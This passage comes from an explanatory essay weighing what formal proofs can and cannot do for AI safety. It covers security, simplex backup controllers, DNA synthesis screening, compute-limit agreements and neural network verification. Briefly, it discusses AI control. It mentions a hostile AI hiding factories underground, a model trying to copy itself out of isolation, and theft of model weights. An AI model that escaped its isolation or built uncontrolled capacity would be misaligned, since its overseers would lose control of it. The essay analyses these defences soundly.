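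Ammann replies that only an exact prediction requires complete data. Knowing limits on where something starts can be enough to prove that it stays within a limit. Omohundro gives the example of a weight oscillating on an ideal spring. Its total energy *E* never changes, and the energy stored in the spring, ½*kx*², can't exceed that total. If the stiffness *k* is 200 newtons per metre and *E* is at most 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. Proving this doesn't require knowing where the weight started or simulating its motion. A commenter doubted that anything this simple exists for a complex neural network. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail and proposed putting constraints around them instead. His reply defends proofs about those constraints but doesn't answer Dickson's point about the systems inside them.

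Dickson also doubts that AI will solve the modelling problem in time. Better AI provers help with proofs, but modelling comes first and is harder, and human experts have already spent millions of hours on it. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding cases that the modellers overlooked.

Finally, a buyer with a valid proof about a machine still has to know that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with the same wiring and no back door. Dickson thinks this would take continuous physical inspection. Ammann proposes a cryptographic link between the proof and the machine, and Omohundro would add sensors that erase the machine's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. These measures would reduce how much inspection the buyer has to do, but the buyer would then have to trust whoever made the sensors.

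### Mars and Baltimore

Dickson's best-known example is the computer system that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified part of it with PropCheck, a tool that checks a design against every legal input and can therefore rule out certain design errors altogether. It can't rule out a faulty transistor or a boulder at the landing site. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the failure risk. On that estimate, even perfect software proofs would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

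Out of 100 missions, that means 50 failures, 10 of them due to software. Perfect software would reduce the total to about 40 (or slightly more, since some of the rescued missions would then fail for another reason). Preventing ten failures is a very good result, but whether the money was well spent also depends on how many of the other 40 it could have prevented. If spending it on parachutes would have prevented 15 failures, the parachutes were the better choice, but if it would have prevented only two, the proofs were. Dickson's percentages measure the size of each part of the problem, while opportunity cost depends on how much of each part the next pound would remove.

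The comparison with Mars gets worse when there is an attacker, because an attacker, unlike the Martian environment, can target a system's weakest part. Suppose a criminal has time for one attempt to take over a water company's control room. Hacking the software would work with probability 60 per cent and bribing an employee with probability 50 per cent, so the criminal hacks the software. If the company then proves that its software is secure, the criminal turns to bribery, and the risk falls only from 60 to 50 per cent, even if every previous attack came through the software.

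But if the attacker is a program with no money and no way to influence the staff, the same proof cuts the risk from 60 per cent to almost nothing. The share of past failures due to software can therefore overstate or badly understate the value of a proof, depending on what else the attacker can do. A capable AI may be more like the criminal than the simple program, since it can write persuasive messages and might get hold of money.

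Omohundro suggested that provable designs could guard against failures like the one in 2024, when a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A commenter replied that engineers must design a safe ship, managers must approve it without cutting safety features, the shipyard must build it as designed, the crew must follow the manuals, and nothing too unexpected can happen during the ship's life. A proof helps with the design, but the commenter doubted that the design was at fault. Omohundro agreed about today's world, but he expects robots to take over much of the physical work, so that formal rules could cover construction and maintenance too. If so, much of the benefit of proofs about ships won't arrive until shipyards are automated.

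### Moving the problem around

Hatfield-Dodds makes the simpler complaint that a team producing a world model, a specification and a proof hasn't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because the team must now convince everyone that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the team went straight to threat modelling.

Moving a problem can still be progress if what remains is easier to check. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) defends formal methods on these grounds, since a person checks a short, readable statement and a computer checks the long argument behind it.

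This works well when the statement is short. The rule for the water tank takes one line, and its world model takes a few more. A model of everything that could happen in a biology laboratory would be enormous, and its mistakes might be as hard to find as mistakes in the AI's plans. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), which lists projects for the field, Hatfield-Dodds suggested the exercise of writing a specification that blocks dangerous outcomes in this case without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on preventing engineered pandemics. This is hard because research that protects people can involve the same steps as research that endangers them. Hatfield-Dodds regards safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine, and would bet against even a simple-sounding physical proof, such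 as one that a lock cannot be picked.

Threat modelling may not be an alternative to world modelling. A threat model of a water tank would include a stuck gauge, a jammed valve and a colleague opening the valve by hand, and an engineer needs the same list to write a sound world model. The two approaches differ only once the list is finished, when the team has to decide whether to turn it into mathematics or simply fix the problems. At Buncefield, someone should have fixed the gauge. The mathematics is more useful when there are too many possible combinations of events for a person to think through.

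### Tools and agents

Hatfield-Dodds is happy for AI to write verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for AI safety research. Some advocates hope it could be one, because if AI systems wrote verified programs for the jobs people want done, perhaps nobody would need to give those jobs to a powerful general-purpose AI.

One problem is competition. Hatfield-Dodds doesn't expect explicit programs to match neural networks at what neural networks do best, so companies will keep using them, and someone will have to deal with their risks. Another commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro predicted that requiring proofs for all potentially dangerous uses would be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

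Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025) is more hopeful. Tegmark wants neural networks to write formally verified code, which people would then use in place of the networks. In his team's tests, AI succeeded at this 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 44 per cent of the time in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The team is now trying to build a verified version of the messaging app Signal. Tegmark also conjectures that the smarter a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that people can extract. If that is right, the part of the problem that worries Hatfield-Dodds would shrink as AI improved. The evidence so far doesn't establish this. People can write a specification for a messaging app, so success with Signal would be only weak evidence that anyone could replace a network that recognises pedestrians.

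The other problem is that a tool easily becomes an agent, a system that takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Suppose somebody asks an AI tool what a robot should do next, sends the answer to the robot, tells the tool what happened and asks again. A few lines of code can repeat this indefinitely, so that the tool controls the robot. According to Hatfield-Dodds, such a loop is the only general difference between a tool and an agent.

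Omohundro replied that people don't need AI systems with their own goals and the freedom to pursue them, since an AI behind a gatekeeper could solve people's problems just as well. He agreed that people may try to turn such a tool into an agent, and saw this as a reason to build infrastructure that refuses unproved commands.

The usefulness of a check therefore depends on where it is. A check inside the AI tool doesn't help once somebody has a copy without it. If the robot itself contains a gatekeeper, it will carry out only actions that have valid proofs, however long the loop runs. But this doesn't stop a robot built without a gatekeeper. A commenter on Dickson's essay described an extreme case, in which a hostile AI builds its own factories somewhere hidden, underground or off the planet. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge" and thought the greatest danger would come before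 all AI ran on proved infrastructure.

He also noted that the task would be easier if powerful AI needed vast data centres, which governments can regulate, but recent results suggested that even models small enough for a phone might do serious harm. Hatfield-Dodds therefore seems to be right about the instability of tools. Omohundro's answer holds for machines that are hard to build or replace, such as a power station, and is much weaker for those an attacker can make at home.

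### Values, institutions and a pause

Wei Dai, who has worked on provable security in cryptography, asked Goldhaber and Omohundro whether they expected to formalize social systems and the properties people want them to have. Dai doesn't think anyone can do this with the current philosophical understanding of human values and agency, and doesn't expect philosophers to make enough progress in time. AI might speed up the philosophy, but Dai considers using AI this way a hard and extremely neglected problem too.

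This problem is more fundamental than Dickson's doubts about models and data, which better science could in principle resolve. Even a perfect simulation of a future society would not tell us whether that society was good, and somebody has to know what "good" means before they can put it in a specification.

Omohundro answered that nobody has to settle these questions now. Researchers could formalize the procedures people use to make choices, such as voting and prediction markets (where people bet on future events), so that everyone could be confident the procedures worked as intended. Dai thought this was much more feasible, but pointed out that it would not stop someone from making a bioweapon with AI, and asked how such a limited plan could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro said the plan was only a first stage that more ambitious ones would depend on. He had signed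 an open letter calling for a pause, but expected any pause to be short and wanted researchers to spend the extra time on provable safety. Dai was still puzzled by his optimism, since cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler.

A less ambitious specification is easier to write but more likely to miss the serious risks. Advocates of formal guarantees therefore need properties that they can state precisely and that would help prevent a catastrophe. Dai's objection doesn't show that no such properties exist, but it does put the burden on advocates to name them.

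Some of the people most worried about AI also want a pause. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On the book's website, the page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers no. It says that a proof about how an AI will behave in the real world is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works. It adds that even if such a proof were possible, demanding one probably wouldn't be worthwhile, since society is right to take justified risks. The page argues that the danger is extreme, like that of a car speeding towards a cliff, rather than a small remaining risk that a proof could remove.

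So even critics this pessimistic don't insist on a proof. But if the best alternative is to stop AI development, formal-methods researchers might not be much good at bringing that about, and some of their work could help. Governments that agreed to a pause would want to check each other's data centres, and Ammann suggests a proof could show how much computing a data centre had used without revealing its other secrets.

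### The claims and the work

Much of this criticism is aimed at what advocates have promised. Hatfield-Dodds reports declining to co-author the GSAI paper, despite strongly supporting the research as part of a diverse portfolio, because the paper seemed uncritical about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. Dickson expects verification to help make cars and drones safer and to reduce faults in the software that runs power plants and waterworks, but rejects Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that provably safe systems could counteract every danger in a well-known survey of catastrophic AI risks. One commenter thought this was a fairly reasonable, if uncharitable, criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims, but complained that Dickson treated the GSAI paper as if it made the same ones.

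Advocates can answer objections of this kind by claiming less, without anyone having to change jobs. Dougherty already does this by presenting proofs as one imperfect layer of defence. Advocates can similarly answer Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that they show feasibility in closed domains and importance in open ones by making both arguments about the same domain.

The objection to the work itself would remain even if every advocate were perfectly careful. To support it, a critic has to show that proofs do not reduce the worst risks and that the same researchers would reduce those risks more by doing something else. Dickson urges people to look for solutions beyond formal verification, but says little about the alternatives and compares none. Hatfield-Dodds names one, threat modelling, but does not estimate how much more it would achieve.

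Still, exaggerated claims can themselves divert money from better projects. Suppose a funder gives £10 million to a proof project, believing it will halve some risk, when it will actually reduce the risk by 1 per cent. The researchers may prove exactly what they said they would. But if another project would have cut the same risk by 5 per cent, a more accurate description of the proofs would have led the funder to support that project instead.

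## Risks that a proof can reduce

Advocates have named quite a few properties that might meet Dai's challenge, in computer security, the control of physical machines, DNA synthesis and agreements between rival AI developers. The value of each proof depends on what could still go wrong after the property has been proved.

### Attacks on software

Memory safety is the property that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it has set aside. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name and then copies in whatever the user types. If the user types 40 bytes, the last 24 overwrite whatever is next to the name in memory. That may include the address of the next instruction, in which case the user can choose what the computer does next. Proving memory safety here means showing that the copying stops by the sixteenth byte for every possible input.

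A proof of access control shows that no sequence of requests lets somebody read or change a file without permission. Other proofs cover protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages. For example, a garage door might open when a remote sends it a secret code. A thief could record the code and play it back, so the remote sends a new code at each press. An engineer could then prove that the door opens at most once per press, provided nobody can guess the codes. But a thief with a radio jammer could stop a code from reaching the door, record it, and use it an hour later. The door would still open only once per press. The engineer should have tried to prove that the door opens only within a second or so of a press, and would have found that this design can't guarantee that.

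AI tools that find bugs help attackers as well as defenders, because both can run them on the same program. Ammann argues that verified software could end this contest, whereas better bug-finding would only give one side a temporary lead. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and a tool has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The defender runs it, fixes about 90 flaws and leaves about 10. If an attacker's run is independent of the defender's, it has the same chance of finding each remaining flaw, and the attacker needs only one. If the tool always misses the same ten, the attacker finds nothing with it but may find all ten with next year's tool. If a program is proved memory-safe and the proof's assumptions hold, it has no memory errors for any tool to find.

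Tools for finding software flaws have become very good. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown flaws in real programs. Anthropic gave it only to vetted cybersecurity partners, but reports of unauthorized access appeared within days.

Many flaws used to be fairly harmless because few people had the skill and time to find them. Once a model can search for them, an obscure flaw in a water company's control software is much more dangerous, and ruling it out permanently is worth more. But defenders have these models too, and a company that can scan its code every night and send out a fix by morning may need a proof less. Proofs should help most with software that is hard to update, such as the code in a pump controller, and with the few programs that everything else depends on. There is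 also far more code to worry about. In the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann observes that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it hasn't kept pace.

A company can get much of the memory safety that a proof would provide by rewriting its old code in a language such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most programs that could make memory errors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having an AI translate a program from C into Rust and prove that the new version does the same thing.

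All these proofs assume that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next. A proof of access control also doesn't help when an employee gives away a password, because whoever receives it then has the permission that the rule requires. Even so, this is the most mature use of proofs, and verified kernels, compilers and cryptographic code already exist.

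### Stolen models and sealed-off programs

Hatfield-Dodds would love to see better software security, but wrote under Ammann's post that it isn't really an AI safety agenda, later adding that it could be part of one. Another commenter thought the connection was much closer, because a company might use a fairly trustworthy AI to help slow the race towards more dangerous systems, and somebody who stole a copy could use it to defeat that plan. The commenter judged in 2025 that the leading companies were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

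A proof could reduce the risk that someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Because the file of weights is large, a thief would need a long time to copy it over the network if the computers holding it never sent out more than a fixed amount of data a day. This property should be simple enough to prove, since enforcing it takes little more than a counter on the outgoing cable. If the file is 1 terabyte and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, copying it takes at least 100 days, unless the thief can compress it. But a busy AI service may have to send its customers much more than this, and at 500 gigabytes a day the thief needs only two days. The limit gives the best protection when few answers go out, for example while a company is still testing a model internally, but it can't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

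Isolation is a stronger property. When several programs share a computer, it means that no program can change or reveal another's data except through channels the owner allows. A proof of isolation works equally well against a criminal who has broken into one customer's program and an AI model trying to copy itself elsewhere, because the proof doesn't depend on how the isolated program behaves.

A proof of isolation relies on assumptions about everything else that can reach the memory. AI models run mostly on specialized chips with their own memory and control software, so a proof about the main processor's operating system covers only part of the machine. Administrators also need some way to change the settings, and a thief can try to gain the same access. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a data centre that would keep its customers apart, obey legal limits on computing and shut out unauthorized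 programs, but they offer it as an example of a problem to work on. Existing proofs of isolation cover small kernels, which are far less complex than a whole AI cluster.

### Machines with a proven backup

The most capable controller for a power grid or a chemical plant may be a neural network too large for anyone to prove much about. Ammann works around this by pairing an advanced controller with a simple backup, a design engineers call the simplex architecture. Before each command takes effect, a switch checks whether the backup could still take over afterwards.

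In the water tank, the backup shuts the valve, which works from any level up to 85 litres. A neural network runs the valve, and the switch checks the level once a second. The level can rise by up to 5 litres between checks. If it is below 80, the network can leave the valve open until the next check, because the level will still be under 85 and the backup will work. At 80 or above, the switch overrules the network and starts to close the valve.

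Each check covers only one second, but the tank stays safe indefinitely because the backup can handle the current level at every check. Either the network's command keeps this true until the next check, or the backup takes over, and the proof about the backup shows that the tank stays safe from then on. The proof still requires reasoning about the long run, but only once and only about the backup, which is simple enough to make this possible.

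Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, give a general form of the rule. They use a function *h*, known as a barrier certificate, which is negative in every unsafe state and positive only where the backup can keep the system safe. The switch hands control to the backup if

*ĥ*(*x*, *u*) − *λ*(*u*) ≤ 0

Here *x* is the current state, *u* is the command the advanced controller proposes, *ĥ* is an estimate of *h* at the next check, and *λ* is the largest possible error in that estimate. The switch also acts if the system might leave its normal operating range before the next check, because *λ* is valid only within that range. For the tank with its valve open, *h* is 85 minus the level. After one second at full flow, *h* will be exactly 80 minus the current level, so *λ* is zero and the result is again the 80-litre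 rule.

Damare and colleagues tried this on a simulated microgrid, a small power network that can run without the main grid. A neural network controlled the voltage from a solar installation, and the backup was a simple controller of a type long used in power engineering. The system stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network.

The backup controller need not be proven safe in advance either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant in which the switch always holds a complete emergency plan that it has already checked. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and an unproven backup controller adds a plan for what to do after it. The switch replaces the old plan with the new one if it can establish that the new one stays safe forever. If it can't, or if the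 calculation takes too long, the machine continues with the old plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is safe whatever the two controllers do, provided the first plan was safe and the switch never accepts an unsafe one.

In simulations, F-16 fighters flew towards the centre of a circle. Neural networks meant to prevent collisions let two of three aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. With the switch added and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet, and in a test with 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet. That half-foot margin would mean very little in real flight, because the switch checked one predicted path for each aircraft rather than a range of possible paths. But a near miss begins at 500 feet, so the 1,500-foot requirement already includes a large margin.

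Fighter jets already carry a system with a backup of this sort. Auto GCAS stops them from flying into the ground by using a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

This kind of guarantee requires a safe fallback. A driverless car can pull over and a drone can land, but a power grid can't stop without causing the blackout its owners want to prevent. Supply chains have a fallback, though a slow one. For example, suppose a vaccine warehouse sends out at most 100 doses a day and its supplier always delivers within 20 days. The fallback is to place a standard order while at least 2,000 doses remain. If an AI planner reviews the stock once a week, it can put off ordering only when at least 2,700 doses are left, since 700 could go out before the next review. The guarantee depends on those limits on demand and delivery time, and both may be exceeded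 in an epidemic, when the warehouse may need to send out far more than 100 doses a day while the supplier is running late.

By late 2026, much of this work was still in simulation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority, so that a learned controller proposes actions but can't carry them out unchecked. *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) presents a safety layer that fits between any scheduling algorithm and a small direct-current grid, and changes commands only as much as safety requires. In simulations with sharply changing renewable power, the layer kept the voltage within its limits. It infers how the grid behaves from the grid's responses, so it doesn't need a wiring plan. That should make it easier to install, but its protection depends on how accurate those inferences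 are.

How much danger a switch removes depends on what the grid's operator would have done without it. The switch prevents accidents if the operator was going to install the AI anyway, but if the operator would have kept the old controller, the main effect is that the grid now runs on AI. *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* presents easier deployment as an advantage, and it may well be one, for instance if it makes electricity cheaper. That economic benefit shouldn't count as a reduction in risk when a funder compares this work with other safety research.

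### DNA synthesis

In 2002 a team made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2017 scientists recreated horsepox, a close relative of smallpox. Companies now make DNA to order, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines to make their own. Stewart argues in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that expertise has been the main barrier to making dangerous pathogens this way, and that AI threatens to remove it.

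People who disagree about whether a proof could help often have different properties in mind. Dickson considers the property that a DNA sequence won't harm anyone. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would mean simulating a whole body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, perhaps the most advanced simulation of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter objected that the GSAI proposals concerned narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. That is true of some of the proposals, but Dickson also quotes a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues want to keep the risk of "harmful applications" below a set bound, and Dickson's objection to that passage seems fair.

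In Omohundro's proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the property to be proved is that the machine prints only those. A verified program can easily check a request against the list, but the design must also prevent anyone from bypassing the program by physically tampering with the machine. The proof doesn't cover the biology, so the board has to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless.

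But biologists often want DNA that nobody has made before. A researcher who wants to try every single-letter change in a gene of 1,000 letters needs 3,000 new sequences, because each letter can change to three others. If the board spent ten minutes on each, this one experiment would take 500 hours of its time. The board would soon have to approve whole families of sequences by rule. Somebody would then have to show that the rule let nothing dangerous through, so the specification would again have to include the biology.

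Ammann suggests a deliberately cautious rule. A virus has to get into human cells to infect people, so one could model each protein that the virus's DNA codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect a human. With 10 viral proteins and 5,000 human ones, this would take 50,000 small simulations, which is a lot of computation but far less than simulating a body would need.

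The rule would also flag useful things, such as some gene therapies. Ammann would therefore build a collection of antibodies that neutralize the flagged proteins, prepare to make them wherever patients are treated, and monitor the environment for the proteins' genes. Machines would block only the sequences for which no antibody could work. Ammann accepts that all this is too hard for current technology.

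It is also unclear whether the rule would be sound. HIV attaches to one protein on a human cell and then to a second, so a test that checks one pair of proteins at a time might miss a combination that matters. Teran reports that biological AI models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses and to handle cases unlike their training data, which an attacker would look for. A sequence that can't get into human cells might also still code for a toxin or infect crops. If the test worked, it would block one very important route to a pandemic, but it would not make DNA synthesis safe.

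Hatfield-Dodds's challenge, to block dangerous work without blocking Esvelt's, applies to both proposals. A strict list would delay much ordinary biology. Ammann's test would delay less, but it would most affect people who study how viruses enter cells, some of whom are developing vaccines.

Companies already screen DNA orders without proofs. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group, check both the sequence and the customer. The usual method compares each sequence with a list of known threats, so an unfamiliar sequence gets through, whereas Omohundro's machine would refuse it. According to Stewart, this kind of screening can miss disguised or newly designed pathogens and orders split between companies, and it raises many false alarms that people have to review. Newer tools try to predict what a sequence does. One study suggested that developers could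 patch their screening tools to catch most of the sequences that current AI can disguise.

In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening of DNA synthesis orders compulsory in the United States. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the think tank FAI helped to organize. The signatories also wanted companies to keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed.

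On 5 November the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, which the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Once the policy is fully in force in October 2027, anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Penalties include up to five years without federal funding.

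The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and Congress has not yet passed a law that would. Wang (王, 2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA") that Esvelt welcomed the policy but worries about sequences shorter than the 50-letter threshold. The policy also applies only within the United States, though Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies might start screening if access to the American market depended on it.

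One part of the policy is very close to Omohundro's proposal. Except during limited offline use, a new benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorized. An engineer could try to prove that a machine does this, because the property concerns an electronic authorization and involves no biology. The screening program would still rely on testing, which is the job of NIST, the government's standards agency. The proof would add some assurance that nobody could avoid the screening by hacking the machine.

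Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write for the non-profit Sentinel Bio that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. The first formal-methods researcher to do so might add a lot, although much of the job is making tamper-proof hardware. But a proof about new machines wouldn't stop someone from using one of the many older ones in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert whom Wang quotes, points out that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it. Gronvall would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic however it started.

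Public proofs could even have a small disadvantage here, because a public register of proven machines would also show which machines had no proof. Monrad and colleagues want to keep attackers unsure about which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who picks one blindly has an 80 per cent chance of being screened. An attacker who knows which suppliers screen can avoid them, and the chance falls to zero.

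### Agreements between rivals

Two countries might agree that nobody will train an AI model with more than 10^26 computer operations, and each might then suspect the other of cheating. For such cases, Ammann suggests a proof that gives away no secrets, which cryptographers call a zero-knowledge proof. In the usual illustration, someone owns a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend believes they are identical. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and the owner says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the owner would be guessing, and would get 20 answers right in a row only about once in a million attempts. The friend is therefore convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

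Counting chips may be enough to check the computing limit. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing up to 10^15 operations a second, can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is under the limit of 10^26. With 20,000 chips the maximum is about 1.7 × 10^26, so the operator has to show that the chips performed less than about 58 per cent of that maximum. To do this, each chip could keep a count of its operations. The operator would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of all the counts, which fixes them without revealing them, and then give a zero-knowledge proof that they add up to less than the limit. The other country would learn that the total is within the limit but nothing about the model.

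But the proof shows only that the counts add up, and they might be false. Each chip therefore needs a counter that its owner can't reset and a secret key to sign the count. Both countries have to trust whoever made the chips, or else inspect some of them. They also have to know that there are no undeclared chips, because the proof about a declared data centre would still be valid if there were a secret one elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues mention hardware such as chips that provably work only in certain places, stop after a certain time, or can be controlled by a remote switch. With these, the countries could prevent some violations instead of discovering them afterwards.

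The specification is also weak because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous the finished model is, which is presumably what the countries care about. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed limit gradually allows more dangerous models.

Human inspectors, the obvious alternative, might notice the building across the road, but a company may refuse to let a rival's inspectors near its models. Inspectors could count the chips while a proof covered what the chips did, and this might save an agreement that would otherwise fail. The proof is useless if the countries don't want an agreement. The technology is also not ready yet. Ammann's 2026 plan proposes building on methods such as zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing, which hides data even from the owner of the machine that processes it, but states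 that adapting them to this problem will take further work.

The table lists the main properties, with the state of the work in late 2026.

| Risk | Provable property | Main assumption | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through memory errors | The program never reads or writes outside its own memory | The hardware works as described | In use for some critical software |
| Unauthorized access | No sequence of requests gets round the permissions | Attackers don't have a valid password | In use for some small systems |
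| Forged or replayed messages | Each action matches a genuine, recent request | Nobody can break the cryptography | In use for some protocols |
| Theft or escape of an AI model | Data leaves only through permitted channels, up to a fixed rate | The proof covers every chip and administrator with access | Proofs for small kernels, not for whole AI clusters |
| Accidents in grids, vehicles and supply chains | A safe backup can always take over | The model allows for the worst real conditions, and the sensors are accurate | Related systems in aircraft; mostly simulations for AI-run grids |
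| Printing dangerous DNA | The machine prints only permitted or authorized sequences | The list or screening program is right, and attackers have no other machine | The US will require such checks on some new machines, but not proofs |
| Engineered viruses | No protein in the sequence lets a virus into human cells | Models of protein interactions miss nothing important | A proposal, beyond current science |
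| Cheating on a computing limit | The recorded operations total less than the limit | Nobody has tampered with the counters or hidden other chips | Cryptographic methods exist, but not yet at this scale |

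## Risks that proofs leave untouched

Every property in that table limits what a program or machine can do. The properties don't cover what an AI model is trying to do or how its words affect readers, and they don't help where nobody has installed the safeguard. A risk can remain because the calculation is too big for today's computers, because nobody knows how to specify the property, or because those who would have to use the proof, such as a rival company, don't want to. Faster computers may eventually solve the first problem, but they won't solve the other two.

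### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never does anything unsafe. Suppose a procedure could decide, for any program, whether it would ever do something unsafe. Take any program P that can't do anything unsafe itself, and write a new program that runs P and then floods the building if P finishes. The new program is unsafe exactly when P finishes. The procedure could therefore tell us whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

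*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at CSER in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns a procedure for *every* program, while engineers need to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. The Cambridge researchers answer that engineers could build one that doesn't.

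A gatekeeper also avoids the problem, because it only checks proofs and never has to decide whether a plan is safe. It will therefore reject some safe plans because they come without a proof. The theorem implies that some such losses are unavoidable, but it doesn't show that they are large.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim (it may say "don't know"), trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

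In the simplest version of the proof, A is an AI system that always gives an answer, and G is a program that runs A on the question of whether G always stops. If A answers yes, G runs forever. If A answers anything else, G stops at once. A "yes" would therefore be false, so a safe A never gives it, and G always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can use this argument to prove that G stops, so people can solve a problem that A can't.

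The proof is correct, but it uses an unusual definition of "safe", under which a system that designed a plague and described it accurately would qualify. In this example, the safe system has to give up answering a contrived question about itself, and declining such a question is not a failure in a gatekeeper. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions could allow all three properties and still be useful in practice. Neither theorem rules out any property in the table.

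### How far a verifier can follow a neural network

The practical difficulties with large models are more serious. A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A verifier can run a network on a whole range of inputs at once, instead of on one input as a test does. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* + *b*, where *a* is between 0 and 1 and *b* is between 2 and 3. Its output is at least 2 × 0 + 2 = 2 and at most 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The verifier passes the range from 2 to 5 to the next layer and repeats this through the last layer. If the final range is within what the specification allows, the verifier has proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

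The ranges don't record how the numbers are related. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates this with a network that has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. One neuron computes −*x*, and another adds *x* and −*x*, so the output is always 0. But a verifier that uses only ranges adds [0, 1] and [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1]. This range is sound, because it contains the true output, but it is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.5.

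These errors can multiply from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of a layer that replaces two inputs between −1 and 1 with their sum and difference. If a second layer adds these, it gets twice the first input, so the true range is −2 to 2. Intervals give −4 to 4, which is twice as wide. Twenty layers of sums and differences would make the range 1,024 times too wide.

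Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a verifier's work between two processors, which forced it to use simple intervals in some places. The resulting bounds differed from those of a tighter method by less than a ten-millionth for networks with two layers, by 2 to 6 for four layers, and by 750 to 792 for six layers. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

Better verifiers keep a formula that relates each neuron to the original inputs, so that *x* − *x* cancels. ReLU makes this harder because it acts differently on positive and negative numbers. When a verifier can't determine which case applies, it can check both separately, but 50 such neurons could require 2^50 cases, or about a thousand trillion. Good tools avoid most of these cases, but the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

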